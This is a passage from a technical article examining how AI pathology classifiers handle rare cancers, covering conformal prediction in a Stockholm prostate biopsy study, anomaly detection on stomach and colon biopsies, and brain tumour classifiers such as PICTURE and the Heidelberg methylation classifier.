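The remedy is to calibrate each class separately, a method called class-conditional or Mondrian conformal prediction. The program compares a candidate label only with calibration cases of that class, so $n$ in the formula becomes the number of calibration cases in the class. The error rate then holds for each class, however rare that class is among the patients.

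This stronger guarantee needs a minimum amount of data. The p-value is smallest when no calibration score is as high as the new one, and even then it is $1/(n+1)$. The program can drop the label only if this smallest value is no greater than $\alpha$, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

| Calibration cases in the class | Smallest possible p-value | Highest confidence at which the program can drop the label |
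|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Below the limit, every prediction set includes the label. A classifier with 15 calibration cases of a rare cancer and an error rate of 5% would list that cancer as a possibility for every patient. The guarantee would hold, but the label's presence in a set would not help identify which patients have the cancer.

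Just above the limit, coverage depends heavily on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. Ding and colleagues calculate that with 10 cases and a target of 90%, the real coverage of the class has about an 11% chance of being below 80%.

### The prostate experiment

Olsson and colleagues used 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men in a Stockholm screening trial. They trained the classifier on 6,951 of them and used the other 837 to calibrate the prediction sets, separately for "benign" and "cancer". The classifier used two deep ensembles of 30 networks each, one to separate benign from malignant patches and one to grade the cancer. A further model combined their outputs for the whole biopsy. The researchers set the error rate for cancer detection at 0.1%.

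They used six test sets, with 3,059 biopsies in total:

- 794 ordinary biopsies from the same trial, laboratory and scanners
- 87 biopsies that 23 specialist pathologists had each graded
- 449 biopsies scanned on two makes of scanner
- 330 biopsies from Karolinska University Hospital, with a different laboratory and scanner
- 1,220 biopsies from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway, also with a different laboratory and scanner
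- 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, of which the classifier had seen few or no examples

On the ordinary biopsies, the classifier alone made 14 errors, 10 of which were missed cancers. With prediction sets, one missed cancer remained and the method flagged 175 biopsies (22%). Flagging 22% of biopsies at random would have caught about 3 of the 14 errors.

The 87 specialist-graded biopsies tested grading, on which pathologists often disagree. At a confidence level of 67%, the prediction sets contained 65% of the individual pathologists' grades, and at 80% they contained 83%. A set with two neighbouring grades can therefore reflect real ambiguity in the tissue.

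On the 179 unusual biopsies, errors fell from 44 to 3, and the method flagged 143 (80%). These totals mix two very different groups. Only 71 of the biopsies contained rare cancers. The other 108 contained benign mimics, harmless tissue that looks like cancer. (The paper's table of biopsy characteristics has 70 cancers and 109 benign cases instead.)

| Tissue | Biopsies | Errors by the classifier alone | Unflagged errors with prediction sets | Flagged |
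|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudohyperplastic cancer | 41 | 4 | 0 | 22 (54%) |
| Foamy gland cancer | 13 | 0 | 0 | 4 (31%) |
| Atrophy-like cancer | 11 | 3 | 1 | 6 (55%) |
| PIN-like cancer | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 (100%) |
| Small-cell cancer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 (67%) |
| All rare cancers | 71 | 10 | 1 | 37 (52%) |
| Benign mimics | 108 | 34 | 2 | 106 (98%) |

The result for rare cancers is encouraging. The classifier alone missed ten of them (14%, compared with 3% of ordinary cancers), and the prediction sets flagged nine of those ten errors. Random flags at the same rate would have caught about five. But ten errors is a small sample, and three of the five rare cancer types had at most 11 biopsies each.

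Most of the rare types in the test are hard to diagnose because they look benign. *Prostatic cancers*, a review of the World Health Organization's classification, lists the atrophic, pseudohyperplastic and foamy gland variants among those with this problem. The one rare cancer that the method missed was of the atrophic type, which resembles shrunken benign glands.

For the benign mimics, the method's flags did not separate right answers from wrong ones. It flagged 106 of the 108 and wrongly labelled the other two as cancer. Both were Cowper's glands, normal glands near the prostate that a biopsy needle sometimes catches. Of the 41 errors that the method removed from the unusual set, 32 came from this group, in which it flagged nearly everything. Mimics also cause errors in other software. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*,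 most of the false alarms were mimics or lesions that looked suspicious for cancer.

The paper counts flagged biopsies as correct in its 2% error rate for the unusual set. A doctor who relies on unflagged results needs the error rate among those results alone. The method was wrong on 3 of the 36 unusual biopsies it left unflagged (8.3%), compared with 1 of 619 for ordinary biopsies (0.16%). For rare cancers alone, the figure was 1 of 34 (2.9%).

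### What a flag tells the pathologist

The method flagged 52% of rare cancers, nearly four times the 14% rate for ordinary cancers but less than twice the 28% rate for ordinary benign biopsies. Grade may explain part of the difference between the cancers. All the rare cancers were in the two lowest of five grades, compared with two-thirds of the ordinary ones, and low-grade cancer may be harder to distinguish from benign tissue whatever its type.

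In routine use, most flagged biopsies would contain only common findings. Suppose 1 biopsy in 100 contains a rare cancer like those in the test, and the other 99 resemble the ordinary test set. Among 1,000 biopsies, the method would flag about 5 of the 10 with rare cancers and about 218 of the other 990. A flag would therefore raise the probability of a rare cancer from 1% to about 2.3%.

The 1% is an assumption, and the true share depends on which cancers count as rare. *Previous, Current, and Future Pharmacotherapy and Diagnosis of Prostate Cancer* estimates that 5–10% of prostate cancers are of a type other than the usual acinar adenocarcinoma. That group includes small-cell carcinoma, but the atrophic, pseudohyperplastic and foamy gland types are variants of the acinar form.

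The flags can still be useful, because a pathologist who reviews all 223 biopsies will see the five rare cancers among them. But every flag means only that the program could rule out neither "benign" nor "cancer". It doesn't show whether the cause is a rare tumour, a benign mimic or a tiny focus of ordinary cancer.

In principle, an empty set could provide that extra information. Olsson and colleagues explain that the method typically outputs one when a case is very different from the training data. Yet at 99.9% confidence it produced no empty sets, even for the unusual tissue. This is a result of arithmetic, because the scores for the two labels sum to 1. The program keeps "benign" whenever the cancer score is below a cut-off $A$, and keeps "cancer" whenever it is above a cut-off $B$. Scores between the cut-offs give both labels if $B$ is lower than $A$ and an empty set if $B$ is higher,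 so the same pair of cut-offs can't produce both kinds of set.

A detector that assigns both labels to some biopsies therefore cannot return an empty set for any biopsy, however unusual the tissue. The grading task, which used much lower confidence levels, produced empty sets for 10 of the 354 ordinary cancers at 67% confidence and 7 at 80%. Because these were ordinary cancers and the number fell as the confidence level rose, an empty set is weak evidence of an unfamiliar tumour.

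### How far the guarantee reaches

The standard formula requires 999 calibration cases in each class for an error rate of 0.1%. Olsson and colleagues had 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers, so the smallest possible p-values would have been 0.21% and 0.27%. Both exceed 0.1%, so the method could not have dropped either label and would have flagged all 794 ordinary biopsies.

The researchers probably used a different formula. Their paper describes the p-value as the proportion of cases with a more extreme score, without the extra 1 in the numerator and denominator, so it can be zero. At an error rate of 0.1%, the program then drops a label whenever the new biopsy fits it worse than every calibration biopsy of that class does.

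This rule also has a guarantee, but a weaker one. If a new cancer is exchangeable with the 366 calibration cancers, it has a 0.27% chance of having the highest score of all 367. The chance is 0.21% for benign biopsies. The guarantee for cancers is therefore about 99.7% rather than the nominal 99.9%, which fits the one miss among 354 ordinary cancers (0.28%).

Even 0.27% is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. For the set they had, the real miss rate is above 0.1% if none of the 366 calibration cancers is among the hardest 0.1% of all cancers. The probability of this is $0.999^{366}$, or 69%. By the same reasoning, the real miss rate has a 16% probability of being above 0.5%. These calculations treat the biopsies as independent, but the 837 calibration biopsies came from only 123 men, so the true uncertainty is larger.

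The rule also makes the flag rate depend on just two calibration biopsies: the cancerous one that the classifier scored lowest for cancer and the benign one it scored highest. If a pathologist had mislabelled either, the method would flag many more biopsies than necessary.

A larger calibration set would fix the arithmetic problem, but the guarantee would still apply only to "benign" and "cancer" as whole classes, which is another case of hidden stratification. If a subtype makes up a share $q$ of all cancers, the method can miss up to $\alpha/q$ of its cases without exceeding the class error rate $\alpha$. With an error rate of 0.27%, it could miss 27% of a subtype that makes up 1% of cancers. With an error rate of 5%, it could miss every case of a subtype that makes up 5%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns that average coverage does not imply coverage of subgroups.

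Even the class-wide guarantee does not cover the unusual biopsies, because the researchers selected them for being unusual, so they were not exchangeable with the calibration biopsies. The good result on rare cancers was observed in 71 biopsies, and no theorem guarantees that it will hold for other rare types.

Differences between hospitals can break the guarantee too. When Olsson and colleagues trained the classifier on images from one make of scanner and tested it on images from the other, the error rate exceeded the chosen rate at every confidence level. The guarantee also failed on the biopsies from Karolinska and Stavanger.

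The researchers used this failure to detect changes in the data, with a statistical test that compared the new predictions with those for the calibration set. The test needed 49 biopsies to detect the change of scanner, 10 to detect the difference at Karolinska and 12 at Stavanger. Benign biopsies made up 33% and 71% of the samples at the two hospitals, compared with 56% in the calibration set, which may have made the differences easier to detect. The test suits a change that affects every slide, but a rare cancer that appears once in 100 biopsies would hardly alter the overall distribution.

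Mehrtens and colleagues tested both kinds of change on lymph node patches with and without breast cancer. Coverage held on new patches from the training clinics but fell below the target at two other clinics and when the researchers changed the proportion of tumour patches. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. Calibrating each class separately gives each class its own error rate, which protects against a change in how common cancer is but not against a change in the mix of subtypes within "cancer". That mix can change when a specialist centre that receives many rare tumours adopts a general hospital's detector.

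They also object to trusting a prediction just because its set contains a single label, and cite the prostate study as an example. The guarantee covers all sets together, and with two classes a set with both labels is always correct, so all errors fall on the single-label and empty sets. A target of 90% coverage is met if 80% of cases get a correct single label, 10% get both labels and 10% get a wrong one. It is also met if 90% get both labels and 10% get a wrong one, although every single-label prediction is then wrong. The benign mimics came close to this extreme, with 98% flagged and no correct single labels.

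The alternative that Mehrtens and colleagues recommend is to choose a confidence threshold $\lambda$ so that accuracy above it reaches a target with high probability:

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This puts the guarantee on the unflagged cases, the ones a doctor may not check, but it can require far more calibration data. On the lymph node patches, the guaranteed accuracy was higher with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000. The guarantee is also an average over all unflagged patients, so it can hide a rare subtype in the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on screening for eye disease, found that conformal prediction brought coverage close to its target, but cautions that this does not make the prediction for any one patient reliable.

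### Rare cancers with their own guarantee

A developer could protect a rare subtype by calibrating it separately. The detector could keep its two labels but drop "cancer" only when the biopsy fits that label worse than every recorded subtype's cut-off allows. Each subtype would then have its own error rate. The data limit would also apply to each subtype, so if even one had too few cases, the detector could never drop "cancer".

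For many rare cancers, researchers could collect the 19 cases needed for an error rate of 5%, but not the 999 needed for 0.1%. Japan has about 114 new patients a year with neuroendocrine carcinoma of the prostate, the group that includes small-cell carcinoma, so collecting 999 cases would take almost nine years even if every patient in the country were included.

Larger datasets help less with rare subtypes than their size suggests. The models in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), one of them developed by the Karolinska group, were trained on 51,247 slides. If developers set aside a tenth of that number for calibration, they would have more than enough benign and cancer slides for 99.9% confidence. But a subtype found on 1 slide in 100 would have about 51 calibration cases, enough for 98% confidence. The Karolinska group plans to examine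 such subtypes separately. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) includes a test on benign and malignant tissue types that pathologists find difficult.

If each rare cancer has its own label, the drawback of calibrating each label separately is that the prediction sets become large. Researchers have measured this mainly on plants and animals, where photographs of rare species are scarce, as slides of rare tumours are. Ding and colleagues' 2023 study included 663 families of plants and animals, with an average of 10 calibration images per family. At 90% coverage, the standard method gave sets of 3.1 labels on average, while calibrating each family separately gave sets of 469. With 75 images per family, separate calibration still gave sets of 55 labels.

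As a compromise, they group classes with similar score distributions and calibrate each group together. With 75 images per family, the sets averaged 3.8 labels, and coverage of individual families was closer to the target than with the standard method. But a class with too few cases to be matched to a group gets the same cut-off as in the standard method, so coverage of the rarest classes doesn't improve.

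Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, studied a more uneven collection of 1,081 plant species. They compared several methods at a target of 90% average coverage:

| Method | Average number of labels per set | Species covered at most half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.57 | 421 |
| Separate calibration for each species | 780 | 0 |
| Standard, with scores adjusted for prevalence | 2.57 | 180 |

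The adjustment in the last row divides each label's softmax score by the share of training images with that label. Suppose a common tumour makes up 50% of the training images and gets a softmax score of 0.60, while a rare one makes up 0.1% and gets 0.02. The ratios are 1.2 and 20, so the program now adds the rare tumour to the set before the common one. The method adds only one label per set on average and more than halves the number of badly covered species. For 180 species, however, the set still includes the correct species no more than half the time, and the guarantee still holds only on average over all images.

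The researchers also blended the standard cut-off with the one for each species. Giving the species cut-off 99% of the weight shrank the average set from 780 labels to 7.6. The guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 80%, although actual coverage stayed close to 90% in the experiments.

A newer method guarantees coverage averaged over classes instead of over patients, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) tests it on 330 of the plant species with a target of 95%. The method's sets averaged 4.4 labels, compared with 263 for separate calibration. When the 33 rarest species instead had ten times the weight of the others, standard sets designed for 90% average coverage reached only 66% on this weighted average, while the new method reached 90%.

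A method can meet its coverage target on average over classes and still miss some classes entirely. With 330 classes and a target of 90%, it could miss every case of 33 classes if it always covered the rest. If classes without calibration cases keep their weight, and their combined weight exceeds the chosen error rate, every prediction set must contain all the labels. Developers can avoid this by reducing the weight of those classes, even to zero, but the guarantee then no longer protects them.

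None of these methods helps with a tumour type that has no label, whatever the error rate or weights.

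## Stomach and colon biopsies: learning only the common findings

Anomaly detection, by contrast, can flag a tumour type that has no label and no training examples, because it only scores how far each new slide departs from the common findings. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues tested this on stomach and colon biopsies in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (*NEJM AI*, October 2024).

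These biopsies suit the approach because ten findings made up about 90% of cases. Six were in the stomach (normal tissue and five kinds of gastritis) and four in the colon (normal tissue, low-grade adenomas and two kinds of polyp). The other 10% of cases contained 56 diseases, including many cancers but also inflammation, benign growths and parasites. The researchers used 1,973 slides of common findings and 200 slides of rarer diseases, 100 for each organ, from the Charité hospital in Berlin. More than half of the study's 5,423 cases are slides of other organs, used only for training.

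### Two ways to score an unfamiliar patch

The first method measures distance. A network pretrained on tissue images, without diagnoses, turns each patch into features $h$. The program stores the features of patches from common findings and compares each new patch $x$ with them. In its usual form, the score is the average distance to the $k$ nearest stored patches $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(k)}$:

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert h(x) - h(x_{(i)}) \rVert$$

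A patch of ordinary gastritis has close neighbours, so it gets a low score. A patch of melanoma that has spread to the stomach should have no close neighbours and get a high score, provided the features capture what is different about it.

The AUROC for whole slides depends heavily on which network extracts the features. With a network pretrained on everyday photographs, it was 0.739 for the stomach and 0.664 for the colon. With CTransPath, which was pretrained on two public collections of tissue slides, it was 0.951 for the stomach and 0.904 for the colon.

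The second method, outlier exposure, trains a network to separate patches of common findings from patches of other organs, which stand in for the unknown diseases. The network gives each patch $x$ a score $a(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is $-\log(1 - a(x))$ for a common finding and $-\log a(x)$ for a stand-in. To tell colon tissue from many similar tissues, the network has to learn in detail what colon tissue looks like. The researchers expect that a tumour will also fail to match what the network learned, even though it never trained on a tumour from that organ.

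Half of the stand-in patches came from the digestive tract and half from organs such as the prostate, kidney, liver and lung. Muscle and connective tissue occur in every organ, so Dippel and colleagues removed stand-in patches that closely resembled the common findings. They also tried different sets of stand-ins:

| Stand-ins used in training | Slide AUROC, stomach | Slide AUROC, colon |
|---|---|---|
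| Everyday photographs | 0.752 | 0.522 |
| Cancers of seven other organs, from TCGA | 0.888 | 0.827 |
| Kidney slides from the Charité | 0.883 | 0.868 |
| Small intestine slides from the Charité | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Mixed organs from the Charité | 0.935 | 0.885 |
| All Charité stand-ins, including the colon (for the stomach) or the stomach (for the colon) | 0.944 | 0.915 |

Photographs failed because the network could distinguish them from tissue slides after a few training steps, without learning anything about the colon. Cancers from TCGA, the public US collection, did worse than ordinary small intestine, although the goal was to detect cancers. TCGA slides come from other laboratories, so the network could partly rely on differences in staining. Tissue from the same laboratory and a neighbouring organ removes that shortcut.

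A network trained with outlier exposure is therefore still a two-class classifier, and its score is its confidence in one of the two classes. It differs from an ordinary classifier in its second class, which covers a wide range of tissue instead of one named disease. The network can still ignore any feature that does not help it tell the colon from other organs.

### Results in Berlin and Munich

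The program scores each patch using ten altered copies of it, a method called test-time augmentation. It then combines the patch scores into one slide score and draws a heatmap of the suspicious regions. How it combines the scores matters because a tumour may fill only a small part of a biopsy. Suppose 10 of 500 patches show tumour and score 0.9, while the others score 0.1. The average is 0.116, barely above a healthy slide's 0.1. Using the highest patch score instead would reveal the tumour, but a single fold in the tissue could produce an equally high score on a healthy slide.

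Folds and other artefacts raise the scores. Regions with artefacts scored higher than normal patches in 81% of pairs for the colon and 76% for the stomach, compared with 90% and 91% for regions with disease. The researchers concluded that artefacts did not have a major influence on their results, which is plausible given the gap between these figures. But a badly prepared slide of healthy tissue could still trigger a false alarm.

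Outlier exposure reached an average slide AUROC of 0.950 for the stomach and 0.910 for the colon. The nearest-neighbour method did about as well on whole slides but worse on single patches, so its heatmaps would be less precise. An autoencoder, which scores each patch by how poorly it reconstructs the image, reached only 0.637 and 0.656.

The researchers then tested the detector without retraining on 349 slides from the pathology institute of LMU Munich, which uses a different scanner. The AUROC was 0.945 for the stomach and 0.859 for the colon. Averaging over altered copies had made little difference in Berlin, but in Munich it raised the stomach AUROC from 0.876 to 0.931 in a comparison on a single data split. The Munich test was somewhat easier than routine use would be, because the researchers excluded slides with pronounced tearing and matched the severity of colon inflammation to that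 in the Berlin slides.

The detector found malignant tumours best. This helps to explain the gap between the organs, because malignant tumours made up a much larger share of the rarer stomach slides than of the rarer colon slides. In Berlin, 60 of the 100 rarer stomach slides showed malignant tumours, compared with 31 of the 100 rarer colon slides. Another 52 of the colon slides showed inflammation. In Munich, the figures for malignant tumours were 24 of 28 for the stomach and 30 of 94 for the colon. The lower AUROC for the colon therefore does not mean that colon cancers are harder to detect than stomach cancers.

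### How many slides a pathologist could skip

A laboratory could use such a detector to clear slides, so that no pathologist has to search them for rare diseases. At a threshold low enough to miss none of the rarer diseases in the test data, the detector could clear 36.2% of stomach slides but only 4.2% of colon slides, even though the two AUROCs differ by just 0.04.

This is because the lowest-scoring diseased slide alone sets this threshold, while the AUROC averages over all diseased slides. If the scores of common and diseased slides followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would typically clear about 43% of the common slides when tested with 100 diseased ones. With an AUROC of 0.91, it would clear about 27%. The stomach result is close to what this calculation predicts, but the colon result is far below it. Some diseased colon slides must therefore have scored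 lower than nearly all slides of common findings.

LMU's *AI in medicine* (2024) quotes Frederick Klauschen, one of the senior researchers, as saying that AI could automatically diagnose "around a quarter to a third of cases". A laboratory with equal numbers of stomach and colon biopsies could clear only about 20% at full sensitivity, so reaching his estimate requires either a larger share of stomach biopsies or missing some disease. Diagnosing the cleared stomach slides also requires a second program, because the anomaly score does not distinguish normal tissue from bacterial gastritis, which needs treatment.

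*Duodenal Biopsy Audit* examined 6,245 biopsies from the first part of the small intestine at a large UK hospital. At least 82.6% showed normal tissue or coeliac disease, and only 0.64%, or about 40 biopsies, contained cancer or precancerous changes. Automating the two common diagnoses could remove over 80% of that workload, a larger saving than the detector achieves, but only if the software could reliably recognise the other biopsies.

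The "full sensitivity" also applies only to the test slides. Dippel and colleagues set the threshold on the same 100 diseased slides per organ that they used to measure sensitivity, so the detector was certain to miss none of them. A new diseased slide from the same source has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below all 100, by the rank argument behind conformal prediction. In a laboratory with 10,000 stomach biopsies a year, 1,000 of them with rarer diseases, the detector would clear about 3,600 slides and miss about 10 diseased ones. The true miss rate has a 37% probability ($0.99^{100}$) of exceeding 1% and a 5% probability of exceeding 3%. Most of the missed slides might show harmless conditions, since tumours scored highest. These estimates assume that new diseased slides are exchangeable with the test slides, which is least likely to hold for the rarest diseases.

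### Disease that a small patch does not show

The detector did poorly on the colon diseases intestinal spirochaetosis, pseudomelanosis and subtle forms of colitis. None is a cancer, but they show that a detector can perform well on average and still miss particular diseases.

In colitis, much of the evidence lies in the arrangement of the crypts, the tube-shaped glands of the colon lining. Chronic inflammation can leave them branched or unevenly spaced, while the cells within a single patch look ordinary. A pathologist sees this irregular arrangement at low magnification. The network scores each patch separately, so it can't detect the pattern, and combining the scores afterwards can't recover it. Dippel and colleagues suggest analysing tissue at several magnifications.

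Spirochaetosis has the opposite problem. The bacteria form a fringe a few micrometres thick on the surface of the colon. Each pixel covers half a micrometre, so the fringe occupies only a few rows of pixels in an otherwise normal patch. Outlier exposure also does little to train the network to detect the fringe, because it does not help to distinguish the colon from a kidney.

Pseudomelanosis is a harmless brown pigment in immune cells of the colon lining. The researchers normalised the stains and randomly changed colours during training so that the network would work on slides from other laboratories. That may have taught it to ignore the colour difference that reveals the pigment. If so, the same training that helped the detector in Munich made it less sensitive to pseudomelanosis.

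A detector can also be right for a doubtful reason, as it was with leiomyoma, a benign muscle tumour. A single patch of leiomyoma often looks the same as normal muscle. The leiomyoma slides still scored high because they contained a lot of muscle, and muscle in deep biopsies tends to score slightly higher than the surface lining. A biopsy with a lot of healthy muscle could score high for the same reason.

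The low-grade adenoma, a precancerous growth and one of the four common colon findings, is the most instructive case for cancer. Colon tissue can change gradually from normal through low-grade and high-grade adenoma to cancer, and neighbouring stages can look alike in a patch. The researchers therefore left low-grade adenomas out of the training data so that the detector would not learn to accept high-grade ones too. Low-grade adenomas still got low scores because they resemble the deep crypts of normal colon tissue. The researchers intended this result, since low-grade adenomas count as common. But it means that the detector treated a type of abnormal growth as familiar without any training examples of it, and the same would happen with a rare cancer that resembled normal tissue.

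*Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025), which compares 23 methods, lists such blurry boundaries between normal and abnormal tissue as typical of pathology images. Larger pretrained networks have not solved this problem. Maier (2026), in *Nineteen Foundation Models and Barrett's Esophagus*, discusses a test on 3,528 slides from 790 patients with a condition of the lower oesophagus that can lead to cancer. The models found cancer but had difficulty with dysplasia, the precancerous stage, on which expert pathologists also often disagree.

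### Would it detect any rare cancer?

According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, the method "can be expected to detect any pathological alteration in the diagnostic tail", including rare cancers. The failures on colon biopsies contradict this claim for disease in general. The claim may be closer to the truth for cancers, but the test included few rare ones.

Of the 91 malignant slides from Berlin, 44 showed adenocarcinomas of the stomach or colon, including the signet-ring type but excluding one rare hepatoid tumour. In Munich, 37 of 54 malignant slides showed these adenocarcinomas. They are uncommon among biopsies but common among cancer patients, and developers can easily collect examples. The remaining 47 malignant slides from Berlin and 17 from Munich showed other cancers, including lymphomas, neuroendocrine tumours, sarcomas and metastases from the breast, lung and skin.

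The paper's lists of rarer diseases have 55 entries for the two Berlin sets. Of these, 45 had at most five slides, including 23 with only one. A detector that catches the only slide of a disease might still miss most future cases. A detector with a true detection rate of 55% would catch five out of five slides one time in 20, and one with a rate of 88% would catch all 23 slides of colorectal adenocarcinoma about as often. Pooling the cancers gives a more precise estimate for cancers as a group, but it can hide a type that the detector usually misses, a problem called hidden stratification.

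The cancers may also not have been entirely new to the nearest-neighbour method. CTransPath learned its features partly from TCGA, which includes stomach and colon cancers, though its training did not use diagnoses. Dippel and colleagues kept TCGA's stomach and colon slides out of their stand-ins to avoid this problem. Outlier exposure does not depend on CTransPath, since it also gave competitive results with a small network trained from scratch.

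A later comparison on lung slides suggests that these results may not carry over to other organs. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 40 existing detectors and one of their own on recognising slides that are neither lung adenocarcinoma nor squamous carcinoma. Outlier exposure had an AUROC of only 0.69 on 115 slides of other lung cancers, such as small-cell and large-cell carcinoma, and 0.82 on benign lung conditions that mimic cancer. The stand-ins were 516 slides of kidney cancer, a distant tissue, so stand-ins from closer organs might have done better, as they did for the stomach and colon.

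The nearest-neighbour method did even worse in one part of this comparison. Kahya and colleagues first combined patch features into a slide representation and trained a classifier to separate the two lung cancers, then measured distances in the classifier's features. The method had an AUROC of 0.43, worse than guessing, for detecting slides with a different kind of stain, which anyone could recognise at a glance. Feature collapse is the likely cause, since colour does not help to separate the two cancers. Dippel and colleagues measured distances in general-purpose features, which is likely one reason their results were much better.

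Kahya and colleagues' own detector also uses general-purpose features, from a foundation model trained on both images and text. For each known cancer $c$, it averages the features of one example slide, $v_c$, and of the written name of the cancer, $t_c$. A new slide with features $z$ gets the score

$$s = \max_c \; z \cdot \mathrm{norm}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2} v_c + \tfrac{1}{2} t_c\right)$$

where norm scales the result to length 1. A low score means that the slide resembles none of the known cancers. The detector reached 0.97 on the benign mimics and 0.87 on the other lung cancers, so rare cancers in the same organ remained the hardest case. Those slides also came from a different collection than the known cancers, which may have made them easier to recognise.

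*Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* (Cheng, September 2026), a digest for doctors, rates the evidence from Dippel and colleagues as "Good", the second level on its scale. It reports the high accuracy on unfamiliar cancers and the missed subtle changes, but it relies on the 2024 results and adds no new patients.

### A rival that trains on rare cases

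Software that learns the rare diseases directly has since been tested prospectively on routine biopsies. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026) evaluated a commercial system from Ibex on 848 consecutive cases in Wales. Several of the researchers work for Ibex. The system's developers had 31 pathologists label 1.7 million patches from 4,273 slides, with extra examples of rare conditions, and trained networks to recognise 34 groups of findings.

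The system detected all 40 malignancies, a category that included high-grade precancerous changes, and raised a false cancer alert in 23 other cases. One of the 40 was an adenocarcinoma that a pathologist had reported as a benign ulcer. Aslam and colleagues had fixed the thresholds beforehand on 150 separate cases, so the result is better evidence about new patients than if they had chosen the thresholds on the test data. Still, 40 out of 40 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 91%. The researchers re-examined only the cases on which the software and the first pathologist disagreed, so a cancer that both missed would have counted as a correct negative.

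These figures are not directly comparable with the 36.2% of stomach slides that the anomaly detector could clear, because the cancer alert has to find only malignancies, while the anomaly detector also had to flag ulcers, benign growths and parasites. In the Welsh test, pathologists reported the cases without the software and the researchers simulated the new order of work afterwards, so the test did not measure savings in practice.

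Very few of the Welsh patients had rare tumours. The system flagged both neuroendocrine tumours and three of four low-grade lymphomas through alerts designed for them. The fourth lymphoma, which had returned after treatment, did not trigger the lymphoma alert but got a high score for carcinoma, so the heatmap still highlighted the right area. Aslam and colleagues use this case to argue for a layered system, with classifiers for specific diseases and a general detector for anything abnormal. One patient is weak evidence for that design. The carcinoma alert was also not a general detector. It caught this lymphoma only because the tissue happened to resemble a cancer the system had learned.

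## Brain tumours: classifiers that can answer "no match"

Two classifiers already diagnose known brain tumours and can decline to classify unfamiliar ones. This ability is necessary because the World Health Organization (WHO) recognises about 109 types of brain and spinal cord tumour, many of them rare. PICTURE uses ordinary tissue slides to choose between two diagnoses, while the Heidelberg classifier uses chemical marks on the tumour's DNA to choose among 184 classes.

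### PICTURE: a warning during surgery

During an operation on a suspected brain cancer, a pathologist freezes a piece of the tissue and examines it within about 15 minutes. The surgeon removes as much as possible of a glioblastoma, the most common and aggressive cancer that starts in the brain, but should leave a lymphoma for radiation and chemotherapy. The two can look alike. According to Pesheva's Harvard Medical School article *AI Distinguishes Glioblastoma From Look-Alike Cancers During Surgery*, the first diagnosis of a brain tumour changes on later examination in about 1 in 20 cases.

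A Harvard-led team developed PICTURE for this decision and described it in *Nature Communications* in September 2025. It combines several pathology foundation models, and the team used 2,141 slides from around the world. The AUROC for separating glioblastoma from lymphoma was 0.989 in the main test and ranged from 0.924 to 0.996 in five outside cohorts. Pesheva writes that PICTURE was right more than 98% of the time, including in all five cohorts, but that figure looks like the AUROC restated as accuracy, which is a different measure. Given one slide of each tumour, PICTURE ranked about 1 in 91 pairs in the wrong order in the main test and about 1 in 13 in the weakest cohort.

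HealthDay's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Can Differentiate Glioblastomas From CNS Lymphoma* (2025) lists three methods behind PICTURE's uncertainty: Bayesian inference, a deep ensemble and a normalizing flow. Bayesian inference treats the class probabilities as uncertain quantities, which stay vague where there is little evidence. The ensemble adds disagreement between models. A normalizing flow estimates how common an image's features $h$ are in the training data. It is a reversible network $f$ that reshapes the training features into a standard bell curve $p_z$, so that

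$$\log p(h) = \log p_z\bigl(f(h)\bigr) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|$$

The last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the features. Suppose a single feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training. Then $f(h) = (h-5)/2$, and the log density is −1.6 for an image with $h = 5$ but −9.6 for one with $h = 13$. A threshold between these values would flag the second image even if every model in the ensemble gave it the same label. A flow gives the exact density under the distribution it has learned, whereas the variational autoencoder in the lymphoma experiment gave only a lower bound. But like any distance measure, a flow misses an unknown tumour whose features fall among those of glioblastoma.

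The team also tested PICTURE on tumours that were neither gliomas (the group that includes glioblastoma) nor lymphomas. It identified samples of 67 such types and marked unfamiliar tumours for human review. Pesheva gives no figures for how many slides of each type PICTURE caught, or for how many glioblastomas and lymphomas it flagged by mistake. The false alarms matter because a system that flagged every slide would also catch all 67 types. The test also included no other gliomas, although rare gliomas are among the tumours most likely to be mistaken for glioblastoma.

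Pathologists have been able to get a "no match" from the Heidelberg classifier since 2016, and several of the lung and lymph node systems had a similar function. PICTURE's developers nevertheless consider its ability to recognise unfamiliar tumours unique among AI systems.

### How the Heidelberg classifier calculates a score

Cells carry chemical tags, called methyl groups, at many sites on their DNA. The pattern of these tags in a tumour reflects the type of cell the tumour grew from and the changes that cell went through as it became cancerous. Tumours that look the same under a microscope can therefore have very different methylation patterns.

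Capper, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours*, measured these patterns in 2,801 reference samples, which they sorted into 82 tumour classes and 9 classes of control tissue. They then trained a random forest, an ensemble of simple decision trees, on the 10,000 most informative sites. It classifies a new tumour in four steps:

1. Each of 10,000 trees applies a series of yes/no rules, such as whether methylation at one site is above a cut-off, and votes for one class.
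2. The raw score $r_k$ of class $k$ is the share of trees that vote for it.
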